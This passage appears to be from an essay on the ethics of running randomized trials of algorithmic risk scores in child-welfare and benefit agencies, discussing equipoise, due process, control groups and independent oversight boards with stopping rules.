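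The usual answer is that displaying an untested score is also an experiment. A county that shows every doubtful score, or hides every one, exposes all families to a policy whose effects it doesn't know and has no comparison group to learn from. Ho and colleagues make a related legal argument. When American courts decide what procedures an agency must follow before taking away a person's benefit, they weigh the risk of a mistaken loss, and an agency that has never measured its errors can't say how large that risk is.

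This answer is convincing only if the agency doesn't know which option is better. It would be wrong to show a score that staff know rests on another person's wages, so those cases should stay out of the trial. The agency must also be willing to change its rule in light of the result, because otherwise the trial would put families at risk without any benefit.

A lottery at a hotline determines only whether a team sees one piece of advice. Britain's control group is a heavier burden because it delays people's money. Neither design would satisfy someone who, like Amsterdam's Participation Council, objects to any experiment on people who depend on the state.

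A county can meet some of these concerns by announcing the trial publicly, having an outside board approve it, and publishing the plan before it starts. The board should see the results during the trial and be able to stop it. The board should also agree beforehand on how large a difference in harm to children would end the trial.
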